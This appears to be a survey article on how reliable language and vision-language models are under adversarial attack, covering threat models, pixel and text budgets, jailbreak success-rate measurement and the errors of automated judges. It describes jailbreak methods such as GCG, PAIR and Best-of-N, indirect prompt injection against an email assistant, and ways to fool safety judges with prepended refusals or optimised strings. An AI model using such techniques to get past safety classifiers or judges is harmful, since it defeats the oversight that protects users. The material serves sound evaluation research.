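# How reliable language and vision-language models are under adversarial attack

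## Adversarial attacks and what reliability means

An adversarial attack is an attempt to make a machine-learning model fail by giving it an input designed for that purpose. An adversarial input may be a photograph with faint noise added, a paragraph that ends in a misleading sentence, or a request worded to get a chatbot to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can be attacked through text, and vision-language models, which also take images, can be attacked through both. A model can do very well on ordinary inputs and still fail on inputs chosen to make it fail, so reliability under attack has to be defined and measured separately.

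### From tokens and pixels to an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It takes a sequence of tokens, computes a probability for each token that might come next, picks one, adds it to the end and repeats the process. Every token already in the sequence affects the next choice, whether it came from the developer, the user, a web page or the model itself. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, found that once a reply has begun with harmful text, the model keeps producing harmful text with no further help from the attacker. When the model picks at random among likely tokens, the same attack can work on one run and fail on the next.

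Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text. They then tune it on instructions and human preferences so that it helps with most requests and refuses some, a stage called alignment. Refusal is therefore a learned tendency to choose certain tokens, and rewording the request can weaken it.

To take in images, a language model usually needs two more parts: a vision encoder, which converts the image into vectors (lists of numbers), and a small projection module, which maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for its tokens (Zini, Addad and Kapusta, 2026, *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*). The mapped vectors join the words in the input sequence, and the language model uses both as context for the next token. LLaVA, an open model that many attack papers use, is built this way, with the encoder from CLIP, a network that learned to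 match pictures with captions from 400 million pairs. Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision instead feeds the image in through extra layers inside the language model, as Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025) explain in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*.

Everything the language model gets from the picture passes through the encoder, which is often a small part of the whole. It held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters in the four models that Zini and colleagues attacked. Pixels are also easier to attack than words because they can be changed by tiny amounts and words can't. An attacker with full access can compute which tiny changes push the output in the wanted direction (the gradient) and follow them.

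### Four failures

The simplest failure is a wrong answer to an ordinary question. Fox and colleagues asked LLaVA 500 questions about photographs, and it answered 87.4% correctly. After they added noise to the photographs that changed no colour value by more than 16 steps out of 255, it answered 76.8% correctly. Reliability has a clear meaning here because human annotators had supplied the right answers beforehand. The model's answer should stay right when the input changes in ways that do not matter to the question.

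An attacker may want a model to give a particular wrong answer, or just any wrong answer. In an example from Zini and colleagues, faint noise on a picture of a military tank led a model to describe an ambulance. They ran two versions of the attack on 1,000 images, one to spoil the description and one to replace it with the description of another image, picked at random. Each altered image produced one description, which a separate language model judged. The first version worked at least 93% of the time on all four models, while the second worked between about 2% and 47% of the time, depending on the model and the amount of noise. Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision "highly robust" to the second version, which almost never worked on it, but the noise still spoiled its descriptions 93% to 97% of the time, only a little less often than those of the other three models. Resistance to a chosen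 description is therefore a narrow kind of reliability, because the model may still describe the image wrongly.

In a jailbreak, the user attacks the model with an input that gets it to comply with a request it is meant to refuse. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines this formally. The attacker takes a harmful request that the model would normally refuse, transforms it into another prompt, and succeeds if a judge (a person, a rule or another model) decides that the reply fulfils the original request. The judge checks for a class of outputs that should never appear, because there is no correct answer to compare the reply with. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that "harmful" has no formal definition, so the judge decides which outputs belong to that class. It adds that a model can pass any such test by refusing everything. Reliability against jailbreaks therefore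 means little unless the tester also reports how useful the model remains.

In prompt injection, the user is honest, and a third party hides instructions in something the model reads on the user's behalf. Carlini and colleagues give the example of an email assistant that a hostile message could hijack into leaking the user's mailbox. The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies this as indirect prompt injection, separate from direct prompting by the user. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is not enough to prevent it, because the hidden instructions may call for an action, such as sending an email, that would be fine if the user had asked for it. The model has to follow the user's instructions and treat text inside a document as information. Rando and colleagues note that success is often easier to establish than with jailbreaks, because evaluators can check whether the email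 was sent.

### Threat models

The claim that a model "resists attacks" is too vague to test. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask for a threat model, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without one, they argue, a defence is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute, since an attacker with no limits could swap the picture for another. In practice, the attacker's goal, access and budget matter most.

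An attack may be untargeted (any error will do) or targeted (the attacker wants a particular output). Access is white-box when the attacker can see the model's weights and gradients, and black-box when the attacker cannot. A black-box attacker may send thousands of queries and adapt to the replies, or may never query the target and instead build the attack on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the closed one, hoping it transfers to the target. The 2019 guide recommends that testers assume the attacker knows how the defence works, which cryptographers call Kerckhoffs's principle. A defence that holds against white-box attackers also holds against black-box ones, but the reverse is not necessarily true.

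For example, in *VisInject* (2026), a user uploads a picture to an assistant and asks a harmless question about it. The attacker controls only the picture's pixels, not the question, the developer's instructions or the model's weights. The attacker has full access to between two and four open models, never queries the deployed one, and may change each colour value by at most 16/255. The attack succeeds if a chosen phrase, or a close variant from a fixed list, appears in the reply. The resulting success rate applies only under these conditions.

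Small differences in what the attacker controls also matter. In their 2023 work on chat models, Carlini and colleagues let the attacker write the user's messages but not the earlier conversation or the special markers that separate the speakers. An earlier attack method had assumed control of the words directly before the model's reply, which makes the attacker's job much easier and does not match how people use chatbots.

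### Budgets for pixels and for words

For images, the budget is a number, ε. The most common rule requires |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i, where x is the original picture and x′ is the altered one. Setting ε = 16/255 gives the 16 steps mentioned above. Some papers scale colours from 0 to 1 and write ε as a decimal. Zini and colleagues used budgets of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.20, which are roughly 13, 26 and 51 steps out of 255. Their largest budget is about three times the largest that Fox and colleagues class as subtle.

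The reasoning behind such a rule is that small changes don't alter the content of the picture, and so don't alter the right answer. But the size of a change is a crude proxy for whether it alters the content. The 2019 guide calls this threat model "highly limited" because real attackers need not keep their changes small, but defends it because it is exact and because a model that fails under it will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions too.

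Text has no agreed equivalent of the pixel limit used for images. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, illustrate the problem with two sentences, one saying that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880 and the other that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881. The sentences share almost all their words but state different facts. Limiting the number of changed words therefore cannot guarantee that the correct answer stays the same, and researchers have set different limits. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) allows one token to be swapped, alongside a standard pixel limit. Carlini and colleagues (2023) allowed 30 tokens. Jia and Liang added a sentence to the end of a paragraph and left the question and answer unchanged.

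Limits on the attacker are harder to define for jailbreaks. Rando and colleagues observe that limiting how much an attacker can change an image's pixels makes sense because the right answer depends on the image. If the attacker pastes a dog into a picture of a cat, a model that answers "dog" hasn't necessarily made a mistake. But it is unacceptable for a model to give harmful instructions whatever the input, so there is no original input for the attacker to stay close to, and nearly all jailbreak studies let the attacker write anything.

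Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, complain that such studies compare attacks by fluency, number of queries, running time or length, in whatever mixture suits them. They propose a budget on how natural the wording is. From a trillion tokens of text they counted how often each token follows each other token, which gives a probability P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁) for every pair. For any eight tokens in a row, the attacker must keep

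(∏ 1/P(wₙ | wₙ₋₁))^(1/7), with n running from 2 to 8,

below 38,276. In other words, a token may follow its neighbour with a probability of about 1 in 38,000 on (geometric) average, but no less. The limit is generous, since 99.9% of ordinary text passes. They also report the computation that each attack used.

The limit blocked the original version of their strongest attack, an automated random search. After they redesigned the search around the limit, its average success rate over ten models was 82%, compared with 89% without the limit. The limit is therefore weak protection, but it is useful for comparing attacks because it puts them under the same constraint, which most published figures for text lack.

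### Counting the damage

Clean accuracy is the share of a model's answers that are correct without an attack, and robust accuracy is the share that are correct under the attack tested. Jia and Liang define both as averages over a test set, scoring the model's answer to each original question for clean accuracy and its answer to the adversary's version for robust accuracy. Attack success rate is the share of the attacker's goals that the test counts as achieved.

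Take 100 questions. Without an attack the model answers 80 correctly, and under attack it answers 30 correctly, with no wrong answer becoming right.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 80 of 100 | 80% |
| Robust accuracy | 30 of 100 | 30% |
| Loss of accuracy | 80 − 30 | 50 points |
| Attack success rate, on questions first answered correctly | 50 of 80 | 62.5% |
| Wrong answers under attack, on all questions | 70 of 100 | 70% |

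The last row counts 20 errors that the model would have made anyway as attack successes. The 2019 guide notes that papers differ on whether an attack counts as successful only if the model was right beforehand, so a reported success rate should state its denominator. It should also state the number of attempts and the judge, which can change the rate just as much. The proviso about wrong answers also matters, because if 5 of the 30 correct answers under attack had been wrong before, only 25 of the original 80 would have stayed correct. Robust accuracy would still be 30%, but the success rate would rise to 55/80, or 68.75%.

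The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. At 16/255, Fox and colleagues found that LLaVA lost 10.6 points and Llama 3.2 Vision lost 6.6, and concluded that Llama had the smaller drop. But Llama started at only 42.8%, so its net loss was about 15% of the answers it first got right, compared with about 12% for LLaVA. Neither ranking is very reliable, because Meta reports 75.2% for the Llama model on the full benchmark and Fox and colleagues suspect a problem with their own setup.

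### Why averages miss the worst case

Robust accuracy should measure how often a model answers correctly when each question is given the most harmful change the budget permits. Nobody can search all the permitted changes, so testers use the most harmful one they find. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit that a stronger attack can only lower, and many published defences later failed against stronger attacks. The results of Fox and colleagues may include such an overestimate. Llama's accuracy was 33.0% at 8/255 and 36.2% at 16/255, but true worst-case accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because the larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does. The difference is, however, within the margin of error for 500 questions.

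Testing on random errors is weaker still. In the 2019 guide's example, a system fails one time in a billion, so a million random trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure. An attacker, however, chooses inputs deliberately.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared random noise with adversarial noise on small networks that classify handwritten digits. Random noise of strength 0.1 (on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1) caused no errors in a network with two hidden layers of 100 units. Noise optimised to fool the same network, with an average strength of only 0.058, made it misclassify every image.

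Geometry explains much of how a model can withstand random noise and still have an error very close by. A linear classifier draws a flat boundary through a space with d dimensions, one for each pixel value. An attacker who knows the boundary can move straight towards it. A random step points almost entirely sideways, with only about 1/√d of its length towards the boundary, so it has to be about √d times as long to cross. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves this ratio for linear classifiers. The ratio is 28 for a digit image of 784 pixels and nearly 390 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, 2016) extends the analysis to curved boundaries, provided that they do not curve too sharply. These theorems concern classifiers, so 390 is not an estimate for a chatbot.

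Rando and colleagues make the same distinction for language models. They accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average but argue that worst-case security has "barely improved".

### From image classifiers to chat models

Spammers were already trying to get past filters in the early 2000s, but the present field dates from 2013, when Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" and found that many of them also fooled networks trained on different data. Over the next five years, as Fox and colleagues recount, researchers turned this finding into standard tools. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a one-step method that made a network label a panda a "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, and stronger methods that take many small steps followed. In 2017 Jia and Liang added misleading sentences to the paragraphs of a reading test, and the average score of sixteen systems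 fell from 75% to 36% (the score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words). With ungrammatical strings of words instead of sentences, four of the systems fell to 7%. People lost only 3.4 points when the added sentence was a random one. By 2023 the targets were aligned chat models. Carlini and colleagues found that existing text attacks succeeded at most 8% of the time against Vicuna, an aligned open model, while altered images could make vision-language models produce almost anything. They also built test cases in which a successful text attack was certain to exist, and the same methods failed to find it, so the low figure was no evidence that Vicuna was safe. Within months, Zou and colleagues published an automated method for finding strings of text that broke through alignment, including on closed models not used in the search.

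## How attack success is counted and judged

Researchers often measure new attacks against GCG, the automated search that Zou and colleagues published in 2023. Later that year, Huang and colleagues reported that their own method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, while GCG succeeded on 31%. But they counted success differently for the two methods. For GCG, they ran 500 steps of the search on each request and sampled one response at the end. For their own method, they left the request unchanged and sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings for how the model picks its tokens, 392 responses in all. A scoring model chose the most promising response, and the request counted as a success if a judge accepted it.

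Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken this to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under the new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Both numbers may be accurate, but the difference between them is weak evidence of which treatment is better.

### What a success rate estimates

In their account, a success rate estimates a probability defined by four things. The goals are the harmful requests of interest. The conditions cover the attacker's access and resources and the model's settings. The success criterion determines which responses count as successes. The aggregation rule determines how several tries at one request combine into a single verdict. Testers can only approximate the goals and the criterion, so they use a list of test requests for the goals and a judge for the criterion. Comparing two rates makes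 sense only if they estimate the same kind of probability and the requests and the judge are sound.

The aggregation rule alone can account for a gap as large as the one Huang and colleagues reported. Suppose each try at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.01 and k = 392, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. A model that refuses such a request 99 times out of 100 will almost always count as broken. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that also gives GCG 392 attempts, one with each of 392 prompts produced during its search.

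Published papers use "top-1" for two different success rates. Suppose an attacker has two ways of rewording ten requests. The first works on four requests and the second on three others. The success rate is 70% if the attacker can use either rewording on any request, but 40% if the attacker must choose one for all ten. The 40% is too high if the attacker chose the better rewording by looking at its results on the same ten requests.

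An average success rate also doesn't show how success is spread across requests, which matters when attackers can retry. Suppose a model always complies with 20 of 100 requests and never with the other 80. The success rate is then 20% with one try per request, and still 20% if a request counts as a success when any of 49 tries works. If every request instead succeeds one time in five, the rate is about 20% with one try but practically 100% with 49.

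Chouldechova and colleagues found a milder shift of this kind when they reran the experiment on Llama 2 13B Chat, with 49 responses per request at each setting. Raising the temperature, which makes the model pick unlikely tokens more often, increased the best-of-49 success rate but left the single-response rate near 20% except at the highest temperatures. Many requests became less likely to succeed at higher temperatures, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small chance per response, which becomes a large chance over 49 responses. Huang and colleagues had concluded that some settings make models more vulnerable. For this model, most of the effect came from counting the best of many responses, although the smaller 7B version showed a clearer rise in the single-response rate.

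An attack that gets many tries should therefore be compared with a baseline that gets as many. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, with about 50 tries per request, but they gave the unmodified requests only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the same 160 unmodified requests from Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that comparison. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 88%, and many others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable. Chouldechova and colleagues also sampled at a temperature of 2.0, well above the default of 0.8 in Ollama, a program for running open models.

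In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried the same thing at temperature 0.8, with 50 unmodified harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. With one response per request, none succeeded under any of their three judges. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% under a check for refusal phrases, 80% under a trained classifier and 50% under a language model that followed a written rubric. An informal manual review gave about 42%. So one refusal is weak evidence that a model will keep refusing, and the measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. Some of the responses counted as successes were incoherent text containing words from the request, and the same may be true of part of the 83% at temperature 2.0.

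Changing the number of tries each attack gets can reverse their ranking. On Vicuna, repeatedly rewording the request succeeded 64% of the time, compared with 32% for DeepInception, which wraps the request in a nested science-fiction story. But rewording had five separate searches of up to five rounds each, while DeepInception had a single response. With rewording cut to one search of five rounds and DeepInception given five responses, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. The change also removed four of rewording's five starting points, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal. Attacks given the same number of responses can also differ in effort, because some call other models or compute gradients.

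Choices that few papers mention can change the measured success rate. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran GCG on Llama 3.1 8B with several defensible versions of the chat format, the filter on allowed tokens and the numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions placed before the conversation. They also point out that test sets are small. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%, and some studies use only 40 or 50 requests. With so few requests, a difference of a few percentage points could be due to chance.

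### Whether the test requests are harmful

Jailbreak tests are built on the assumption that the model should refuse. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, ten for each of 16 categories. Without any attack, models complied with between 31% and 52% of the requests overall, and with 80% to 94% in some categories. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many of these figures could be explained by requests that don't violate the policies under any reasonable reading, rather than by very unsafe models. One such request asked how the subscription model of adult websites works, and another asked how to use adult dating apps successfully.

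They then checked the ten requests about political activities against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force at the time. Complying with one would clearly violate the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly fine. Many asked whether the model *could* do something, so a model that answered "yes, tell me more about your campaign" had not yet done it. Chu and colleagues had singled out this category because attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 despite OpenAI's ban. That success rate can't show that the attacks overcame the ban, because only one of the ten requests clearly called for a violation.

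Comparisons between categories are also flawed because nobody has matched the requests for difficulty. A model may look weaker on adult content than on hate speech only because the adult-content requests were milder. In AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, Beyer and colleagues also found ambiguous items, including questions about drugs that are legal in some countries. They recommend keeping only requests that most or all developers would want a model to refuse. This makes the test fairer but leaves out the contested cases, where developers' rules differ most.

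### How a judge's errors change the rate

Hundreds of thousands of responses are too many for people to read, so a program nearly always judges them. The program may search for refusal phrases, or it may be a classifier trained for the task or a general language model with grading instructions. Each kind sometimes counts a failed attack as a success, which raises the measured success rate, and sometimes misses a successful one, which lowers it.

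Let a be the true success rate. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly flags. Real successes make up a share a of all responses, so they contribute TPR × a to the flagged total. Failures make up 1 − a and contribute FPR × (1 − a). The expected measured rate is therefore

measured rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a).

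As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes for language models that grade any kind of answer, the raw rate is biased unless the judge is perfect. (Misses and false alarms can cancel, but only by coincidence.)

A single accuracy figure for the judge does not reveal the bias. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two equally safe models, both with a = 0.5, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. This happens, for instance, if the judge has a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second:

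0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46

0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60

The second model looks much less safe only because its writing style triggers more false alarms from the judge. Something similar can happen in practice. Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked two of Anthropic's models and scored the results with two judges. Under a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a ChatGPT judge, the figures were 64% and 36%.

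False positives inflate the measured attack success rate most when real successes are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 responses are real successes, and the judge has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 90 of the real successes and 495 of the 9,900 failures. The measured success rate is 5.85%, nearly six times the true rate of 1%, and about 85% of the counted successes are false.

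Repeated tries make this worse, because every failed try is another chance for a false alarm. Nguyen and colleagues consider a judge that wrongly counts 1% of failed tries as successes when the attacker gets 50 tries per request. If the errors are independent, about 39.5% of requests will count as successes even though the attack never works. At a 5% error rate, the share would be 92%. Beyer and colleagues therefore argue that attacks with many tries need a separate category and a check by hand.

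If both error rates are known, the formula can be turned round to recover the true rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends:

a = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

In the example above, the correction gives (0.0585 − 0.05) / (0.9 − 0.05) = 0.01, which is the true rate. But testers have to estimate the judge's error rates from a sample of responses labelled by people, and small errors in those estimates can distort the result badly when successes are rare. An estimated FPR of 0.04 instead of 0.05 would give a rate of about 2.2%, more than double the correct value, and an estimate of 0.06 would give a negative rate. The correction is also unreliable for a judge that is only slightly better than guessing, because it divides by TPR − FPR, which is then close to zero.

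### How well judges agree with people

The most visible disagreements involve the search for refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks on three open models with 50 requests each. Translating the request into a language with little training data succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success. Under the rubric judge it succeeded in 4 of 150 (2.7%), so the same attack ranked first by one method and last by the other. In 31 of the 50 Vicuna responses they reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English. But the rubric judge was more lenient than the trained classifier on DeepInception, counting 56 successes out of 150 while the classifier counted none. Without human labels, it is impossible to tell which was wrong.

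*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) uses human labels from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests that comes with a trained classifier and 596 responses, each labelled by three people. Gao ran the classifier and three small general models on those responses. Precision is the share of flagged responses that people also called harmful, and recall is the true positive rate. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

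| Judge | Precision | Recall | Share of responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

People rated about 45% of the responses harmful, but the success rate for the same responses ranges from 3% to 53% depending on the judge. The three general models were small and Gao did not tune their instructions, so their poor recall may not carry over to larger models.

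As a quick correction, Gao suggests multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision. For the classifier this gives 44%, close to the true rate. For Qwen2.5-7B it lowers the measured 8% slightly, because it removes false alarms but can't restore the harmful responses that the judge missed. Precision also depends on how often the attack really works. A judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.05 has a precision of 95% when half the responses are harmful, but 15% when one in a hundred is, so a precision measured in one experiment can't simply be reused in another.

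Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, tested judges on responses to attacks and reached a much bleaker result. They put 100 randomly chosen requests from HarmBench's 400 to four open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using five attacks. The first repeated the plain request. The second was GCG, and the third was a version of GCG that uses a judge's scores to guide its search. The fourth was PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. The fifth was Best-of-N, which randomly changes characters in the request and tries again, up to 10,000 times.

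A judge model trained on StrongREJECT rated every response. StrongREJECT scores how much a response actually helps with a forbidden request. People then labelled only the responses the judge flagged, on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 and above counting as harmful. They rated willingness to comply, so instructions that would fail in practice still counted as harmful.

People judged 5,205 of the 6,642 responses that the StrongREJECT judge had accepted to be harmless, or nearly four out of five. The researchers labelled 2,370 of the responses themselves, and workers on a labelling service labelled the other 4,272 (the paper also gives the total as 6,442 in one place). The paper reports the harmless responses as 22% of the total and the 1,437 harmful ones as 78%, but these percentages are swapped, since 1,437 of 6,642 is 22%. The counts also fit better with the paper's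 statement that the number of responses falls with each step up the scale, because then levels 3 to 5, the harmful ones, can't hold more than 60% of the responses.

Four other judges did little better than guessing. On 2,746 responses chosen so that half were harmful for each attack and model, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time on plain requests to Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on plain requests to the larger Gemma model. Neither changing the threshold for flagging a response nor averaging several judges solved the problem. On some requests, nearly all the judges gave the same wrong verdict.

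In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the judge's precision. This correction is rough, because an attack may produce several flagged responses to one request and needs only one of them to be a real success. Schwinn and colleagues show that confidence in a success rises with the number of flagged responses, and they advise testers to collect several per request instead of stopping at the first.

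### Why the audits disagree

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best, JADES, splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. It matched the human labels on 92.3% of the first set and 95.2% of the second. A rubric judge based on StrongREJECT reached 89.5% and 93.0%, and the HarmBench classifier reached 88.3% on the first set. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives one overall verdict, had the lowest F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) on the first set.

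The HarmBench classifier, which all three studies test, was right about 90% of the time in Gao's, 88% in Mu's and around half the time in the cases that Schwinn and colleagues report, so the samples must explain much of the difference. Mu's first set of 400 responses includes refusals, most of which are easy to judge. The second set leaves refusals out, but only 73 of its 330 responses are successes. Labelling every response a failure would be right 78% of the time, which makes the 85.5% accuracy of JailbreakBench's judge on this set much less impressive. Its precision was only 64.7%. Schwinn and colleagues removed every response that their first judge labelled harmless and then balanced the rest, so few easy cases remained and guessing would score 50%.

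"Coin flip" therefore describes how well judges sort responses that another judge has already marked as successful attacks. They would do much better on an ordinary mixture with many plain refusals. The design also leaves out real successes that the first judge missed. For best-of-N, however, the hard cases are the ones that matter, because the attack continues until a judge marks some response as successful.

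The studies also define success differently. Mu counts partial success as success, and so do Schwinn and colleagues, but Schwinn's labellers gave full marks for willing compliance even when the content was wrong. The rubric based on StrongREJECT also scores how specific and convincing a response is, and JailMeter, another of Mu's judges, checks whether the answer is complete enough. A judge built on one definition will lose points against labels built on another, even if it reads every response correctly. Mu's judges were also newer on the whole, since five of the six ran on the same recent 27-billion-parameter model. Each of Mu's two datasets comes from researchers who had also designed one of the six judges, although JADES ranked first on both, including the one made by a rival judge's developers.

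Checks that attack researchers run on their own judges vary just as widely:

- In *Break Me If You Can* (2026), people confirmed 94.2% of the responses that a majority of three judges had flagged, compared with 22% in the audit by Schwinn and colleagues. An attack that usually works leaves little room for false alarms, so both figures can be right.
- *Into the Gray Zone* (2026) used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash as judges. They largely agreed with one another, but put the success rate 25 points above the human figure for responses from GPT-5 and 15 points above it for Claude Sonnet 4.5. There were only 20 samples, so 25 points is five responses.
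- *ATTCK-R* (2026) tested three judges on 279 labelled conversations and got F1 scores of 86%, 66% and 62%.
- *SynChain* (2026) had people review 100 runs of AI agents that operate a computer, without showing them the judge's verdicts. They agreed with it on 96, and the other four were false alarms.

The agreement in *SynChain* is so high partly because the judge could check a log of the agent's actions, which leaves less to interpretation than deciding whether a text is harmful. A validation can also understate a judge's error, as the figures from *ATTCK-R* show. The paper estimates a false positive rate of 12% and a false negative rate of 15%, and derives a margin of about 2.5 points either way on the success rate. By the formula above, those error rates add 12 points to the measured success rate when the attack never works and subtract 15 when it always does. The error stays within 2.5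 points only if the true rate is between about 35% and 54%.

### Attacks on judges

A user may also try to fool the judge to get harmful output past a filter, and a developer may do so to make a model look safe. Gao took responses that each judge had correctly flagged, left the harmful text as it was and added harmless text around it. A refusal sentence at the start alone changed the verdict of the three general models in 39% to 88% of cases. At least one of four kinds of addition worked in 57% to 100% of cases, although for two of the models these rates are based on only 16 and 47 responses. The HarmBench classifier changed its verdict in 3.4% of cases.

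The classifier was weaker against an attacker who could see its weights. Gao used GCG to search for a short string that would change its verdict to "harmless" and, with a small search budget, found one for 21 of 30 responses. Two people then reviewed 80 of the responses that had fooled a judge and, after settling their disagreements, agreed that all 80 were still harmful. In two cases, the opening refusal had also misled one of the reviewers.

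A judge's errors can distort an honest experiment. If a defence makes a model apologise before it complies, a judge that reacts to the apology will rate the model as safer even though it still complies. An attack that uses the judge's scores to guide its search may find responses that score higher without being more harmful. Schwinn and colleagues compared responses from early and late in attacks' searches, and people did not find the later ones clearly more harmful.

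Judges that read images have the same weakness. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language models that score images for safety or for how well they match a caption. The attack changed no colour value by more than 8 steps out of 255 and was tuned with full access to the model. On 750 unsafe images, it raised the average safety score from Qwen2.5-VL 7B from 28 to 83 out of 100 under a short grading instruction, and from 11 to 55 under a detailed policy. Random noise raised the first score only to 33 and left the second almost unchanged. LLaVA-1.5's average score rose only from 78 to 80 under the short instruction, but it had already rated the unsafe images as fairly safe.

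The threat to closed judges is much less clear. Caption-matching scores rose by 4 to 11 points when Wang and colleagues built the changes on the 7B Qwen model and tried them on a 32B version. On GPT-5, the three scores they tested rose by only 0.02, 0.22 and 0.70 points out of 100. Gains that small would hardly affect a ranking, though Wang and colleagues call this robust transfer.

### Reporting practices that the evidence supports

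To make a success rate interpretable, a study should state which requests, model and settings it used, how many tries the attacker gets, when the attacker stops, and whether the percentage counts responses or requests. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving the unmodified requests as many tries as the attack, to separate the effect of the attack from that of asking again. They also recommend reporting success at several budgets, because a single budget can favour one method. Studies that score image attacks by similarity to a target description should also state the threshold.

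The judge needs to be tested on responses from the same attacks and models, with error rates for each, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. Beyer and colleagues consider about 100 responses a manageable number to check by hand. That is enough to show that a judge is badly wrong, as with the translated requests, but too few for fine corrections. If a judge wrongly flags 5 of 100 harmless responses, its true false positive rate could be between about 2% and 11%. When successes are rare, it is better for people to read all the flagged responses, which in the earlier example would mean 585 out of 10,000. They still need to read a sample of unflagged responses to find out what the judge misses.

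The judge that decides the final score should also differ from any model that helped build the attack. Nguyen and colleagues admit that their study did not meet this standard, because the model behind their rubric judge also wrote the prompts for a persuasion-based attack. That attack ranked first under the rubric judge, with a 53% success rate, compared with 7% under the trained classifier. Gao adds that researchers should try to fool the judge at least once, using changes that leave the harmful content in place, and report how often they succeed.

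Beyer and colleagues also give arguments against setting standards too high. Small test sets keep experiments affordable, and 50 requests are enough to reveal a large effect. Other fields, such as image generation, have advanced quickly with flawed measures. One harmful response, read by a person, is enough to prove that a weakness exists, without measuring a success rate. The stricter rules matter for claims that one model is safer than another or that a defence has reduced the risk, particularly when the difference is only a few points.

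## Experiments on images with full access to the model

Many experiments on images avoid the judging problems described above, because researchers can compare a model's caption or answer with ones that people wrote beforehand. The attacker has white-box access, and the standard way to search for the most harmful change is projected gradient descent.

### Projected gradient descent

The attacker starts with a picture x, a question p and the correct answer, which is a sequence of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The model gives each of these tokens a probability, and the loss combines the probabilities into one number:

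L = −Σ log P(yₜ | earlier tokens, x, p).

The loss is low when the model gives the correct answer a high probability. To spoil the answer, the attacker looks for a change that raises the loss as far as possible while moving no colour value by more than ε:

1. Run the model on the picture and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the effect on the loss of a slight increase in each colour value.
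3. Move every colour value by a small step, up if its gradient is positive and down if it is negative.
4. Clip the result, so that any value more than ε from the original goes back to the limit.
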